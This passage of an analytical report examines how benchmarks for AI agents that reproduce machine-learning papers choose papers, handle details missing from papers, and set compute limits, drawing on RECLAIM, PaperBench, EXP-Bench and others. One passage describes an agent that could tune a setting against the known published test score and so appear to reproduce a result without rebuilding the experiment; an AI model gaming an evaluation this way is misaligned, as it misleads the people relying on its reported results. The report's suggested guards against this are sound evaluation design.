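The agent fully verified 687 of the 1,000 papers. A scoring rule then assigned the tiers. Missing weights add one point, missing code adds two, and missing data adds three unless the paper uses a standard public dataset. Papers with no points go into Run, those with one point go into Retrain, and those with two go into Reimplement. A paper that lacks both code and weights scores three points but still goes into Reimplement, because an agent can write the code and train the model. A paper whose own dataset is missing is blocked, because nobody can rebuild the data from a description.

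The result is an estimate of what authors at a large machine learning conference release:

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 verified papers |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights (Run) | 33% |
| Code and data, but no weights (Retrain) | 44% |
| No code, though the data are public (Reimplement) | 13% |
| Too little for any attempt (blocked) | 5% |
| Not applicable, because the paper is not empirical | 5% |

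A builder who required public code, data and weights would exclude two thirds of these papers. Dropping the weights requirement would bring most of the excluded papers back, but it would mean training the models.

The share of papers found to have code depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Salunkhe and colleagues cite *Paper2Code*, which found GitHub links in the abstracts of only 19.5% of papers at three 2024 venues. Many authors put the link in the body of the paper or include the code in the supplement, so a builder who searches only abstracts would wrongly conclude that most papers have no code.

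The shares also come from the agent's work alone, because people checked only the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues later considered for the benchmark. The 313 papers that the agent did not fully verify are a larger source of uncertainty. The true share of Run-tier papers in the sample could range from 23%, if none of the 313 belonged in that tier, to 54%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but papers with scattered or badly labelled artifacts may well be harder to verify, in which case 33% is too high.

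Removing the blocked and non-empirical papers left 620. Salunkhe and colleagues selected 200 of these for a human audit, twice as many as they needed, so that they could replace papers that failed. They divided the 200 equally among the tiers because a proportional division would have left only about a dozen Reimplement papers in a benchmark of 100, too few to measure how well agents perform without code. The equal division makes Reimplement papers a third of the benchmark, though they are only 13% of the verified papers, so an average over all the tasks does not represent the conference unless the reader reweights it by tier.

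Within each tier, they set quotas for several bands of estimated compute and filled each quota with the papers that had the lowest estimates. In the lowest band of the Retrain tier, 215 papers were eligible, and half needed an hour or more on an H100. All 13 papers chosen had an estimate of zero hours. An agent has to train a model in this tier, so the chosen papers presumably use small models or simulations that barely need a GPU. In the lowest band of the Run tier, the 13 papers chosen came from the 9% of 148 eligible papers with the lowest estimates.

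The quotas for the higher bands had the opposite effect, because they brought in more compute-heavy papers than a random draw would have. The median paper in the audit pool needed 14.78 H100-hours, compared with 3.95 among all eligible papers. Within a crowded band, however, the selected papers needed unusually little compute for that band, because those needing the least were chosen first. Reweighting can correct for the quotas but not for this selection rule, which gave many papers no chance of being chosen. Drawing at random within each band would have avoided this problem but required somewhat more compute.

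During the audit, Salunkhe and colleagues opened the evidence behind every judgement about an artifact and overruled the agent where it was wrong. When a paper seemed to have no code, another model searched the web again, since failing to find code is weak evidence that it does not exist. Where an artifact seemed to make a Reimplement paper impossible, two further agents independently looked for a workaround. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded the paper only if both agents failed, a rule that kept two papers in the set.

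Salunkhe and colleagues also removed papers whose smallest useful experiment needed a paid or closed model, to limit the cost of a run and measure it in GPU time. This rule removed 15 papers, or 7.5% of the audit pool. PaperBench has a similar filter but doesn't report how many papers it removed, so the 7.5% is a useful hint of how much such a rule excludes. The share is probably higher among papers about language models. After replacing three papers that exceeded the compute limit, Salunkhe and colleagues released 100 papers, with 34 in the Run tier and 33 in each of the other two.

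### Popular code, obscure code and code that others have checked

Some builders also consider how well known a paper is. For *EXP-Bench*, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for influential NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024 papers with public code, using citation counts and GitHub activity, including stars. Each ICLR paper they chose has more than 100 stars, and one on generating animations has 11,093. They extracted 461 tasks from 51 papers, about nine from each. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed, but it may not open the paper.

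Their selection includes papers that PaperBench's filters would probably have removed. One presents TorchRL, a software library for reinforcement learning, and another presents AgentBench, a test of language models that requires access to OpenAI's models. The selection also includes a paper on dividing a training run among several chips, a kind of infrastructure work that benchmarks rarely cover.

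In *SUPER* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington chose obscure code because most research code has few users and poor documentation. The median repository in their main set has 14 stars. They took papers from the Papers With Code database, kept only those that work with text and have code from 2021 or later, and wrote 45 tasks by hand. Freelance experts solved each task to supply the right answer. The researchers dropped tasks whose solutions would not run in their test environment, such as those that required a different version of Python.

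Every task in *SUPER* is also designed to run without a GPU in at most ten minutes, which keeps the benchmark cheap. An instruction might tell the agent to load only the first ten examples of a dataset or to train for a single pass. Many tasks also replace the paper's dataset or model with another. A correct answer therefore often matches the number the experts got but no result in the paper, so the benchmark measures whether an agent can get unfamiliar code to work more than whether it can reproduce a published result.

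Kim and colleagues applied the strictest screen when they built AutoExperiment. They considered only papers that outside teams had already replicated in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, and chose those with well-maintained code that closely matched the paper's description. They then ran the code themselves to confirm the results. An agent's failure on one of these tasks therefore can't be attributed to a flawed paper, but only four papers passed the screen, and they are much tidier than most.

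| Benchmark | Source of the papers | Main screens | Papers | Does the agent get the authors' code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | ICML 2024 spotlights and orals | Author affiliations, experiments on one machine, open models, enough detail, an author's help | 20 | No |
| CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues | CodeOcean, three fields | Python or R, short and stable runs, results already reproduced | 90 | Yes |
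| RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 papers on arXiv | Reachable data, no paid models, compute limit, cheapest first within each band | 100 | Yes, if the authors released it |
| EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024 | Citations, GitHub activity, public code | 51 | Yes, with key scripts removed |
| *SUPER*, main set | Papers With Code | Text only, 2021 or later, no GPU needed | 45 code repositories | Yes |
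| AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues | Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge | Earlier replication by others, well-maintained code, close match between paper and code | 4 | Yes, with one to five functions removed |

Four of the six benchmarks require public code. PaperBench does not, but Starace and colleagues note that the authors' code is online for almost all of its papers. So of the six, only RECLAIM provides much evidence about papers whose authors never released their code.

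### What to publish about rejected papers

Readers can judge a benchmark's coverage only if they know what its builders removed. Nadgir and colleagues document this well for a second set of CORE-Bench tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering. They started with 30 tasks, removed 12, edited 8 and added 6, which left 24. After more runs they removed another 5, leaving 19.

Counts can still mislead if papers fail several filters. Suppose 30 papers out of 100 fail an affiliation filter, 20 fail a closed-model filter, and 15 fail both. If the affiliation filter comes first, it removes 30 papers and the closed-model filter removes only 5. In the reverse order, the closed-model filter removes 20 and the affiliation filter 15. Both orders leave the same 65 papers, but the first makes closed models look like a minor issue. A builder can avoid this by applying every filter to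 every paper, which costs little when a language model does the screening.

A builder should publish:

- The size of the starting pool and what it already lacks. RECLAIM's pool, for instance, contains no papers without an arXiv version.
- The order of the filters, with the number of papers before and after each one, and the number that would fail each filter on its own.
- The exact wording of each rule, including any prompt and the name of the model that applied it.
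- The error rate in a random sample of rejected papers that a person has read. Reading only the papers that pass will never reveal a wrongful rejection.
- The number of papers that the screening could not classify, separate from the number it rejected.
- The research areas, estimated compute and share of company authors before and after each filter. A rule that mentions only hardware may turn out to remove most of the companies' papers.
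- How many authors agreed, refused or did not answer, if the benchmark needed their help.
- The rule for choosing among the papers that passed, and each paper's chance of selection.
- Any tasks removed or changed after release, with the reason.
- A list of the rejected papers and the filters they failed. The papers are already public, and another team with more money or better access could turn some of them into tasks.

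## Supplying what the paper leaves out: page limits, missing details and missing code

Papers that pass the screening still leave things out. Starace and colleagues accepted only papers detailed enough to replicate from scratch, but wrote an addendum of clarifications for each one. A failure caused by an omission can look like the agent's mistake, so a builder has to decide how to handle omissions before running the task.

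### Whether page limits are to blame

Lack of space is an obvious explanation for missing details. ICML limits the main text to eight pages and NeurIPS to nine (2026), with one more page for accepted papers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 22 highly cited papers and concluded that describing an experiment precisely often takes more space than academic publications allow.

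But neither conference limits appendices, which go into the same PDF as the main text. Authors can also upload code and data separately, and NeurIPS accepts a file of up to 100 MB. Page limits therefore don't explain why a 30-page PDF omits a learning rate, which takes half a line.

Trends in documentation also suggest that page limits are not the main reason papers leave out details. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, published between 2014 and 2024, for seven kinds of information, including the hardware used. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that specify hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and by 11.7 points a year afterwards. Naming a chip takes a few words, so many authors had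 probably left it out because nobody asked. The checklist made no visible difference to code sharing, which rose by about 5 points a year before and after.

Page limits may still do harm indirectly by pushing details into appendices. ICML lets reviewers decide whether to read the appendices, and NeurIPS does not require them to read supplementary material. If an appendix lacks a value, quite possibly nobody except the authors ever checked it. Page limits therefore seem to explain why omissions go unnoticed better than they explain why authors make them. One way to test this would be to compare conference papers with similar papers from a journal without a page limit.

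### Where the missing detail is

Authors may never have written a detail down, may have put it only in their code, or may have described one thing and programmed another. Each problem needs a different remedy, but someone who has only the paper cannot tell which one it is.

Details missing from a paper may still be recoverable. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of this tacit knowledge. An agent can recover the first kind from the code of papers that the target paper cites, and the second only by running the experiment and watching, for example, how the training error develops. The third kind consists of habits shared by a whole field, such as the standard way to prepare a well-known dataset. Some details cannot be recovered with certainty. For example, one paper in the study by Gundersen and colleagues used part of a dataset without specifying which part.

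Details that exist only in the code are often default values that the authors never thought about. An agent with the code uses them automatically, but without it the agent has to guess.

When the paper and the code disagree, a task builder has to decide which one the agent should follow. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding such disagreements, counts mismatches in formulas, algorithms and logic. It leaves out mismatched hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, chosen before training) because users can usually change them in the code. This is reasonable for checking whether the code implements the method, but a wrong learning rate can easily make an agent miss its target.

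ICML publishes the supplementary code that authors submitted for review, but authors can revise the paper after acceptance and again after the conference. ICML has no way to attach new code to the final version, so authors have to link to it elsewhere. A builder who combines the final paper with the code from the review site may therefore be using two different versions of the work.

### How often code and paper fail to match

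Iversen and colleagues measured these gaps with AuditOwl, a system in which a language model agent compares a paper's claims with its code. They drew 100 empirical papers at random from the main track of NeurIPS 2025 and could retrieve code for 87. AuditOwl raised 609 discrepancies in those papers, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most concerned incomplete code or a difference between the paper's description and the code. Only 8% of papers had code that AuditOwl could locate for every result it traced.

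Eleven machine learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial, so false alarms explain little of the total. The check did not measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed, so the true number could be much higher than 609.

The 8% is not the share of papers with usable code, because an agent in RECLAIM needs the code for only one result, and a paper can include that code even if it lacks the scripts for half its tables. But a builder who sorts papers by whether a code repository exists will misclassify some, because the repository may lack the script behind the target result. The agent then has to write that script, and a supposed reproduction becomes partly a replication. The builder can avoid this by tracing the target result to the code that produces it before setting the task.

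In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 GitHub issues, which are public reports of problems with code, concerning 1,149 papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. A language model selected the issues that concerned reproducibility. In every group of papers, the largest category was "silent wrong setup", with 52% to 59% of issues. The name suggests that the code runs without an error message but with the wrong configuration. An agent may find this harder to handle than a crash, because no error alerts it to the problem.

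These figures do not measure how many papers have problems, because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one relevant issue. A repository without reported issues may work, or nobody may have tried it. Popular code also attracts more reports, and many of the issues came from a few heavily used repositories.

Li and colleagues then asked agents to predict the reported problems by reading the paper and code, without running anything. The best agent used GPT-5.5. For about 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers, its first ten findings included at least one related to a problem that a user had reported. It identified 25% of the individual issues exactly. Each run cost $1.26, so a builder could afford to audit every candidate paper this way before choosing a target.

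It is less clear how many of the agent's warnings were groundless. Li and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3.5%, but that rate includes only problems the agent still reported after the authors had fixed them, and leaves out other mistaken warnings.

### How much open code helps

Gundersen and colleagues started with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 required data or hardware the team could not get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the authors. It reproduced at least some of the results for six of the seven papers with public code and data (86%), but for only five of the 15 with public data alone (33%).

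The difference is large, but the samples are tiny. If code made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. The standard for success was also low, since one of the six papers with code counts as a success although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. Careful authors may also be more likely to release code. Still, agents also did better on papers with code. The best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and weights, and 12% of those without code.

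Gundersen and colleagues also recorded the problems they met in each paper. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Problem | Papers with the problem | Of these, not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 | 5 |
| Hyperparameters or other experimental settings not shared | 6 | 2 |
| Dataset found online differs from the one described | 5 | 5 |
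| Division into training and test data not described | 4 | 4 |
| Random seeds not specified | 4 | 0 |

A missing hyperparameter did less damage than missing information about the data, perhaps because a researcher can try several values but cannot easily guess which examples were in the test set. The zero in the last row probably does not mean that random seeds are unimportant. Gundersen and colleagues classed missing seeds as a problem with the code, so they would have noticed it mainly in papers that shared code, and nearly all attempts to reproduce those papers succeeded anyway.

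The figures of 86% and 33% have since become the basis of a much larger estimate. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Another 27% of the 2024 papers used open data without sharing code. To estimate how many papers others could reproduce, they multiplied these shares by the two success rates:

0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

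The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The 2024 estimate equals the share of papers with code and data only by coincidence. Coakley and colleagues say that they inferred these rates and did not test them. The calculation assumes that the success rates from 22 famous papers hold for every conference and every year, and it counts no successes among papers with private data. Even the 86% is very uncertain, because six successes out of seven give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 97%.

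The increase in sharing is better established than the reproduction rates, because Coakley and colleagues measured it directly. In 2014, a researcher who wanted to build on a paper usually had to write the code. By 2024, most papers came with at least some code, so a benchmark that withholds the authors' code now tests a less common situation.

### One missing value, four kinds of task

The SharpZO example can show how a builder's options affect a task. Suppose the authors had set μ, the distance from the current prompt to each of the two points where SharpZO computes the error, to 0.001 but had left it out of the paper.

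The choice matters because μ can be wrong in both directions. If it is too large, the two points lie so far apart that the difference between them no longer describes the slope at the current prompt. If it is too small, the two errors are almost equal, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic swamps the difference. The inaccuracy of the estimate is roughly

aμ² + b/μ

where a depends on the shape of the error function and b on the amount of rounding. An expert would know that a reasonable range exists but would have to experiment to find it.

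An addendum can supply details that a paper leaves out. Starace and colleagues gathered the clarifications in PaperBench's addenda while paper authors were checking the rubrics. The addenda also mark parts of a paper that the agent need not replicate. If an addendum gives a setting such as μ = 0.001, the agent does not have to choose it but still has to write and run the whole method, so the task mostly measures whether the agent can implement a complete description.

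This only works for omissions that somebody notices. PaperBench's rubrics can be very specific: one criterion requires a program to sort rewards into 32 bins. If a rubric contained such a number but the paper and addendum did not, an agent could lose credit for a reasonable choice. Before releasing a task, a builder should check that the agent can find or work out every value in the rubric.

Where necessary, Starace and colleagues also wrote a second addendum of reference information for grading, which only the judge sees. A builder could leave the choice of μ to the agent and use such a note to grade it fairly, for example by recording that the authors used 0.001 and that anything between 0.0001 and 0.01 is acceptable. The task would then also measure whether the agent can choose a sensible value.

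Help from authors can also narrow what an agent checks. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which agents used checklists filled in by each paper's authors. The checklists helped agents decide what to run on a limited budget, but sometimes led them to follow only the path the authors had declared and miss problems elsewhere in the code. Another agent, whose checklist gave no starting point, traced a table's values back to the supplied datasets and inspected the code that generated them.

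If the agent gets the authors' code, the setting μ is probably in a configuration file, and the agent can run the experiment without learning that it exists. The task then measures whether the agent can install and run other people's software. Li and colleagues argue that this is closer to everyday research, in which people rerun and extend existing code.

The task becomes harder if the released file contains μ = 0.01, left over from another dataset. The agent may then get a poor result from code that appears to work, and has to find out why. A builder who first confirms that the code gives the published result, as Siegel and colleagues did for CORE-Bench, removes such cases and so loses a test of debugging. The released code can also be flawed as a reference solution. According to Starace and colleagues, the code behind the PaperBench papers is often incomplete or contains bugs, and they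 would not expect it to earn full marks.

A builder could follow Kim and colleagues' AutoExperiment and give the agent the paper's code with only the function that estimates the direction of improvement deleted. If that function read μ from a configuration file, the agent can still find it there and only has to write the formula. If the authors typed its value, 0.001, directly into the function, the agent also has to guess the value. Two tasks that look equally difficult could therefore test different things. A builder can prevent this by listing every constant that disappears with a deleted function and deciding whether to give it to the agent.

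An agent that gets neither the value nor the code has to notice that μ is missing, think of a plausible range and try some values. This tests research judgement as well as programming, but its difficulty depends on how much computing time the agent has. RECLAIM's smallest grant would be enough for more than 100 attempts at SharpZO, but if each run took six H100-hours, the agent could try only one value.

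The agent also knows the target, so it could try values of μ until the accuracy on the test images comes close enough to 79.42%, without learning whether it has rebuilt the authors' experiment. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an astronomy paper that left enough open to allow twelve different analyses, all of which ran. They gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one of them gave the published value of about 2.70. An agent that knew the published value could have picked that analysis. For SharpZO, the builder could require the agent to choose μ on training images it has set aside before it uses the test images, and have the judge confirm this from the logs.

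A builder can also combine these options by running the same tasks once with the missing values supplied and once without them. The difference in scores shows how many failures come from gaps in the papers.

### What someone inside a lab could look up

An employee of a frontier lab can usually rerun a colleague's experiment more easily than an outsider working from a paper. The employee can presumably open the code, look up μ in the settings saved with the original run, and compare the logs. If that fails, the employee may be able to ask the colleague in person.

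*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes implementation tricks and configuration choices that are never written down. Other people learn them through direct contact with the lab or by painstaking reverse-engineering. Authors also leave out most of their failed attempts when they turn months of work into a paper. An employee might hear that μ = 0.01 ruined last month's runs, while an outsider has to rediscover this.

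Some evidence suggests that contacting a paper's authors helps with replication. Gundersen and colleagues report that Raff's success rate in his replication study rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the original authors. The contact may not explain the whole increase, because authors who reply may be the ones whose papers are well documented.

Records of internal work have gaps too. Code written for a few colleagues may have no instructions, the people who could explain it may have left, and internal notes, like papers, can disagree with the code. Labs publish little about how complete their records are, so it is hard to judge how often an employee replicating internal work would get stuck.

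The same comparison applies to agents that work inside a lab. Salunkhe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both say their researchers increasingly leave agents to run experiments. If these agents can read the internal code and logs, a benchmark that withholds the code and the missing values may underestimate how useful they are. A benchmark that provides an addendum may overestimate it, because the agent gets details that it never had to ask for.

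A builder could imitate a lab more closely by letting the agent ask for missing details. The paper's author would write these down in advance, and a second language model would reveal each one only when the agent asked about it. The builder could then check the record of questions to see whether the agent noticed that μ was missing before it used its computing time.

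## Setting the compute limit

The compute limit determines how many attempts an agent can make, so it is part of a task's difficulty. Compute also affects which tasks exist, because researchers publish only experiments they could pay for, and task builders include only papers whose experiments they can afford to have agents repeat. The agent then gets its own compute allowance, which is the figure people usually quote.

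### What PaperBench and RECLAIM allow

PaperBench includes only papers that others could replicate on a single machine. In their own tests, Starace and colleagues gave each agent 12 hours on a machine with one A10. An A10 has about an eighth of an H100's peak speed, so each attempt had about 1.5 H100-hours available. But the benchmark's rules don't limit runtime or hardware and only encourage researchers to report what they used, so two published PaperBench scores may come from very different amounts of compute.

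Grading uses compute too. Starace and colleagues allowed 12 hours for the rerun of each agent's script, but the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, less than 1% of the allowance. Some presumably crashed early and others probably ran small versions of the experiments, so the average is a poor measure of how much compute the papers need. In RECLAIM, the judge can recompute a metric from saved outputs but never repeats the experiment, so the builder needs compute for a long training run only once.

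A builder can also remove the need for compute by having the agent only write code, which the judge grades by reading, as in the variant PaperBench Code-Dev. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4% on this variant, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark. Code-Dev scores therefore account for only about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in full scores, which suggests that running experiments tests something that writing code does not.

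RECLAIM includes a compute limit for each target. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated how much compute each target needs and gave the agent 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours accordingly. Of the 100 papers, 59 have the smallest limit, 29 the middle one and 12 the largest. The benchmark has no papers with estimates above 96 H100-hours.

The cap probably excludes few papers. Half of the eligible papers needed less than 4 H100-hours even before Salunkhe and colleagues applied the cap. Raising it to 1,000 H100-hours would admit some larger experiments, but not work that never reached the conference because the researchers lacked the chips.

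### How good the estimates are

Only 20 of the 100 compute estimates came directly from the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues had to work out the rest, for instance from the size of the model and the length of training. Where a paper does report its hardware and running time, the calculation is simple:

H100-hours = number of chips × hours × speed relative to an H100

For SharpZO, this gives 1 × 0.2117 × 0.32 ≈ 0.07. The factor 0.32 is close to the ratio of an A100's peak 16-bit speed to an H100's. A program that spends much of its time loading images would gain less from the faster chip, so even an estimate based on reported times can be too low.

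Compute estimates can be far too low. In one published attempt, an agent tried to replicate a result from a paper by Sun and colleagues on LayerNorm Scaling, which changes how strongly each layer of a language model contributes to the output. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that the replication needed 1 H100-hour. The agent's first training run took about three, and the agent then trained a second model without the change for comparison. The whole attempt used 6.2 of the 8 hours granted.

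The agent had enough compute despite this error because its grant was eight times the estimate. For four other papers, the grant only equals the estimate, at 8 H100-hours for three of them and 96 for the fourth. If any of those estimates is too low by a factor of three, even an agent that makes no mistakes will run out of compute before it reaches the target. A builder could avoid this by granting a fixed multiple of each estimate, say four times, and running a few of the targets that need the most compute as a check.

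### The cheapest configuration that supports the claim

Salunkhe and colleagues could keep the grants small because each target is the cheapest configuration that supports its paper's central claim. They argue that an experiment smaller than the headline one can typically support the same claim. SAI put the median cost of fully rerunning an ICML 2026 oral at about $8,900, whereas 96 H100-hours cost $192 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume.

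The rule keeps many papers in the benchmark that would otherwise need too much compute, and the agent still has to get the method working. But it also changes what a success means. Sun and colleagues study depth in large language models, yet the target uses a model with only 130 million parameters. They report a perplexity of 25.76 with their method and 26.73 without it (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The agent got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. Its result with the method was within the tolerance, and the judge accepted it as a reproduction, but the method's advantage was only 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper.

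The agent trained each model only once, so chance may explain much of the difference. Even if it doesn't, the result is weak evidence about whether the method helps a model a thousand times larger, which is what someone deciding whether to use it in an expensive training run would want to know.

Some claims hold only at large scale, so the rule requires a configuration large enough to establish them. If that configuration exceeds the cap, the paper is excluded. Together, the rule and the cap therefore favour methods whose benefits are visible in small experiments.

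### From H100-hours to a frontier training run

People usually measure the size of a training run in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 of them per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real programs run below the peak, and 40% is a reasonable figure for well-tuned training. On that assumption, RECLAIM's largest grant provides

96 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 operations.

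Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, says this figure includes the later stages of training and quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less". A commenter there points out that the largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

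A run of 10^26 operations is about 730,000 times the size of RECLAIM's largest grant. At the same 40% of peak speed, it would take 70 million H100-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. If agents' programs reached only 20%, which is quite possible for research code, the ratio would be nearly 1.5 million.

| | H100-hours | Operations at 40% of peak | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
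| PaperBench attempt (12 hours on one A10) | 1.5 | 2 × 10^18 | 1 in 46 million |
| RECLAIM, smallest grant | 8 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1 in 8.8 million |
| RECLAIM, largest grant | 96 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1 in 730,000 |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 70 million | 10^26 | 1 |

An agent can still train a language model with 1.4 × 10^20 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. The largest grant would be enough to train one model with about 1.1 billion parameters. If the agent needed five attempts, each model could have only about 480 million parameters.

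### Work that does not fit under the cap

Some problems arise only when many machines work together. Suppose a chip, or the equipment around it, fails once in 50,000 hours of use. An agent that spends all 96 H100-hours then has about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing a failure. A training run of 70 million H100-hours would have about 1,400 failures, or one an hour for two months on 50,000 chips. The people running it need software that saves progress, replaces the broken machine and continues. They also have to notice when a chip is slow or returns wrong numbers without stopping. None of the tasks in PaperBench or RECLAIM can test this properly, because their experiments are too small for such failures to matter.

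Long runs also can't easily be repeated. An agent working on SharpZO can throw away a bad result and start again. If the error in a run costing $140 million suddenly rises after five weeks, the team has to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint or change a setting, and it won't find out what the other choices would have led to. Such decisions depend on judgement and weak evidence from smaller runs, and an agent with a generous compute limit for a small experiment rarely has to make them.

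A related skill is predicting a large run from small ones. Suppose that the part of the error that more training can remove depends on the number of operations C as follows, for two training recipes with invented numbers:

recipe A: (C / 10^20)^−0.050

recipe B: 1.02 × (C / 10^20)^−0.055

At 10^20 operations, which is most of RECLAIM's largest grant, recipe A has 2% less error. The two are equal at about 5 × 10^21, and at 10^26 recipe B has about 5% less. An agent that compared them only at the cap would choose the wrong one. It could instead train models of several sizes and compare the slopes. But between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, the recipes' relative error changes by only about 2%, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

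Researchers also have to share a cluster, and RECLAIM covers some of that work. Agents book time on a shared machine and choose how many chips to reserve and for how long. Idle time during a reservation counts against their compute limit, so they have a reason to plan. But waiting in the queue doesn't count, and an agent never has to persuade anyone that its experiment deserves 500 chips more than a colleague's does. In a company that is short of compute, choosing which experiments to run may matter as much as running them well.

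### Why agents left most of their compute unspent

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that compute does not limit reproduction in their benchmark. Failed runs used 29% of their compute grant on average, and one would expect them to use up the grant if it were too small. In the 96-hour group, the agents used 6.2% of their compute and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

They also publish an estimate for every paper, which makes it possible to compare what the agents spent with what the experiments needed:

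| Grant in H100-hours | Papers | Average estimated need | Average spent per attempt | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.80 |
| 32 | 29 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 3.55 |
| 96 | 12 | 53.9 | 6.0 | 2.54 |

For the papers estimated to need the least compute, agents used about twice the estimate, which leaves room for a failed run or two. For the papers estimated to need the most, they used about a ninth of the estimate. Unless the estimates are far too high, most of those attempts never ran the target experiment in full. The agents also used less compute on these papers than on the middle group, even though the limit was three times as high.

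So agents left compute unused mostly because they got stuck or gave up. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the benchmark's 400 attempts, was to write a new version of all or part of the method without checking it against any number in the paper. In 13 attempts the agent never launched an experiment. More compute would not have helped with either problem.

The limit may still matter for better agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest mean score of the four models, used 13.5% of its compute in the 96-hour group, while MiniMax-M2.7, which had the lowest, used 2.3%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost. An agent that reliably reached the full experiment would use much more compute and might run out on the papers with little margin.

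A compute limit can also constrain agents that never reach it. RECLAIM's software rejects any reservation that could use more compute than remains in the grant. An agent that has used 40 of its 96 hours on preparation therefore cannot reserve 60 hours for the main experiment, and if it stops there, the records show that it left more than half its compute unused. Each attempt is also limited to 300 rounds of tool use, which an agent might reach first. Salunkhe and colleagues do not report how often either happened in the 96-hour group.

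The falling scores are not good evidence that needing more compute makes a task harder. None of the 12 papers in the 96-hour group came with all three of code, data and weights. Eight had no code and four had no weights. If agents had succeeded as often on these papers as they did in the same tiers overall, they would have reproduced about 7 of the 48 results. They reproduced one, so missing artifacts probably explain only part of the gap. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that papers needing more compute are also more complex, because they more often require a full training run rather than only a test of a finished model. That seems plausible, but with 12 papers it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from that of missing artifacts.

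The results also don't show what would happen above the cap. Running the same working script on 50 datasets takes 50 times as much compute as running it on one but is hardly more difficult. Training one model on 50 machines can take the same amount of compute and be much harder, because the machines have to exchange results continually and one failure can stop them all. A benchmark with larger tasks could be harder or easier than RECLAIM, depending on why its tasks need more compute.

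A tighter limit can cause runs to fail. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, a benchmark that asks agents to match results from journals in the Nature family and allows four hours per task. Its builders attribute 24.4% of failed runs to a lack of time or budget. To test whether a limit matters, a builder could run the same agents on the same tasks with the normal limit and with three times as much compute. If the scores don't change, the normal limit is enough for those agents, though the builder should repeat the test when better agents appear.

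### Whether labs also work at small scale

Comparing a benchmark task with a finished training run may be unfair. Because a large run can cost $140 million, a lab presumably tests most ideas on small models and keeps the large runs for the few that work. If so, tasks below the cap could resemble much of a lab's daily research, even though they look nothing like its largest runs.

Some evidence from Anthropic fits this argument. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and not just from more compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast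 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

Both findings concern the compute used to train models, however, and finding an algorithm that reduces this compute may itself take large experiments. Kaplan gives a more direct reason to think small tests are useful. Researchers can use a model's error in predicting text to forecast how capable it will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But this error does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. An idea for improving that stage needs a different test, which may have to start from a fairly capable model.

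Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the main difficulty with small tests. Many improvements help little or even do harm at small scale, and become more valuable as training runs grow. His example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Using hypothetical numbers, he supposes that it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, which is close to RECLAIM's cap, and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested the design at the smaller size would see a 10% gain and might reasonably drop it.

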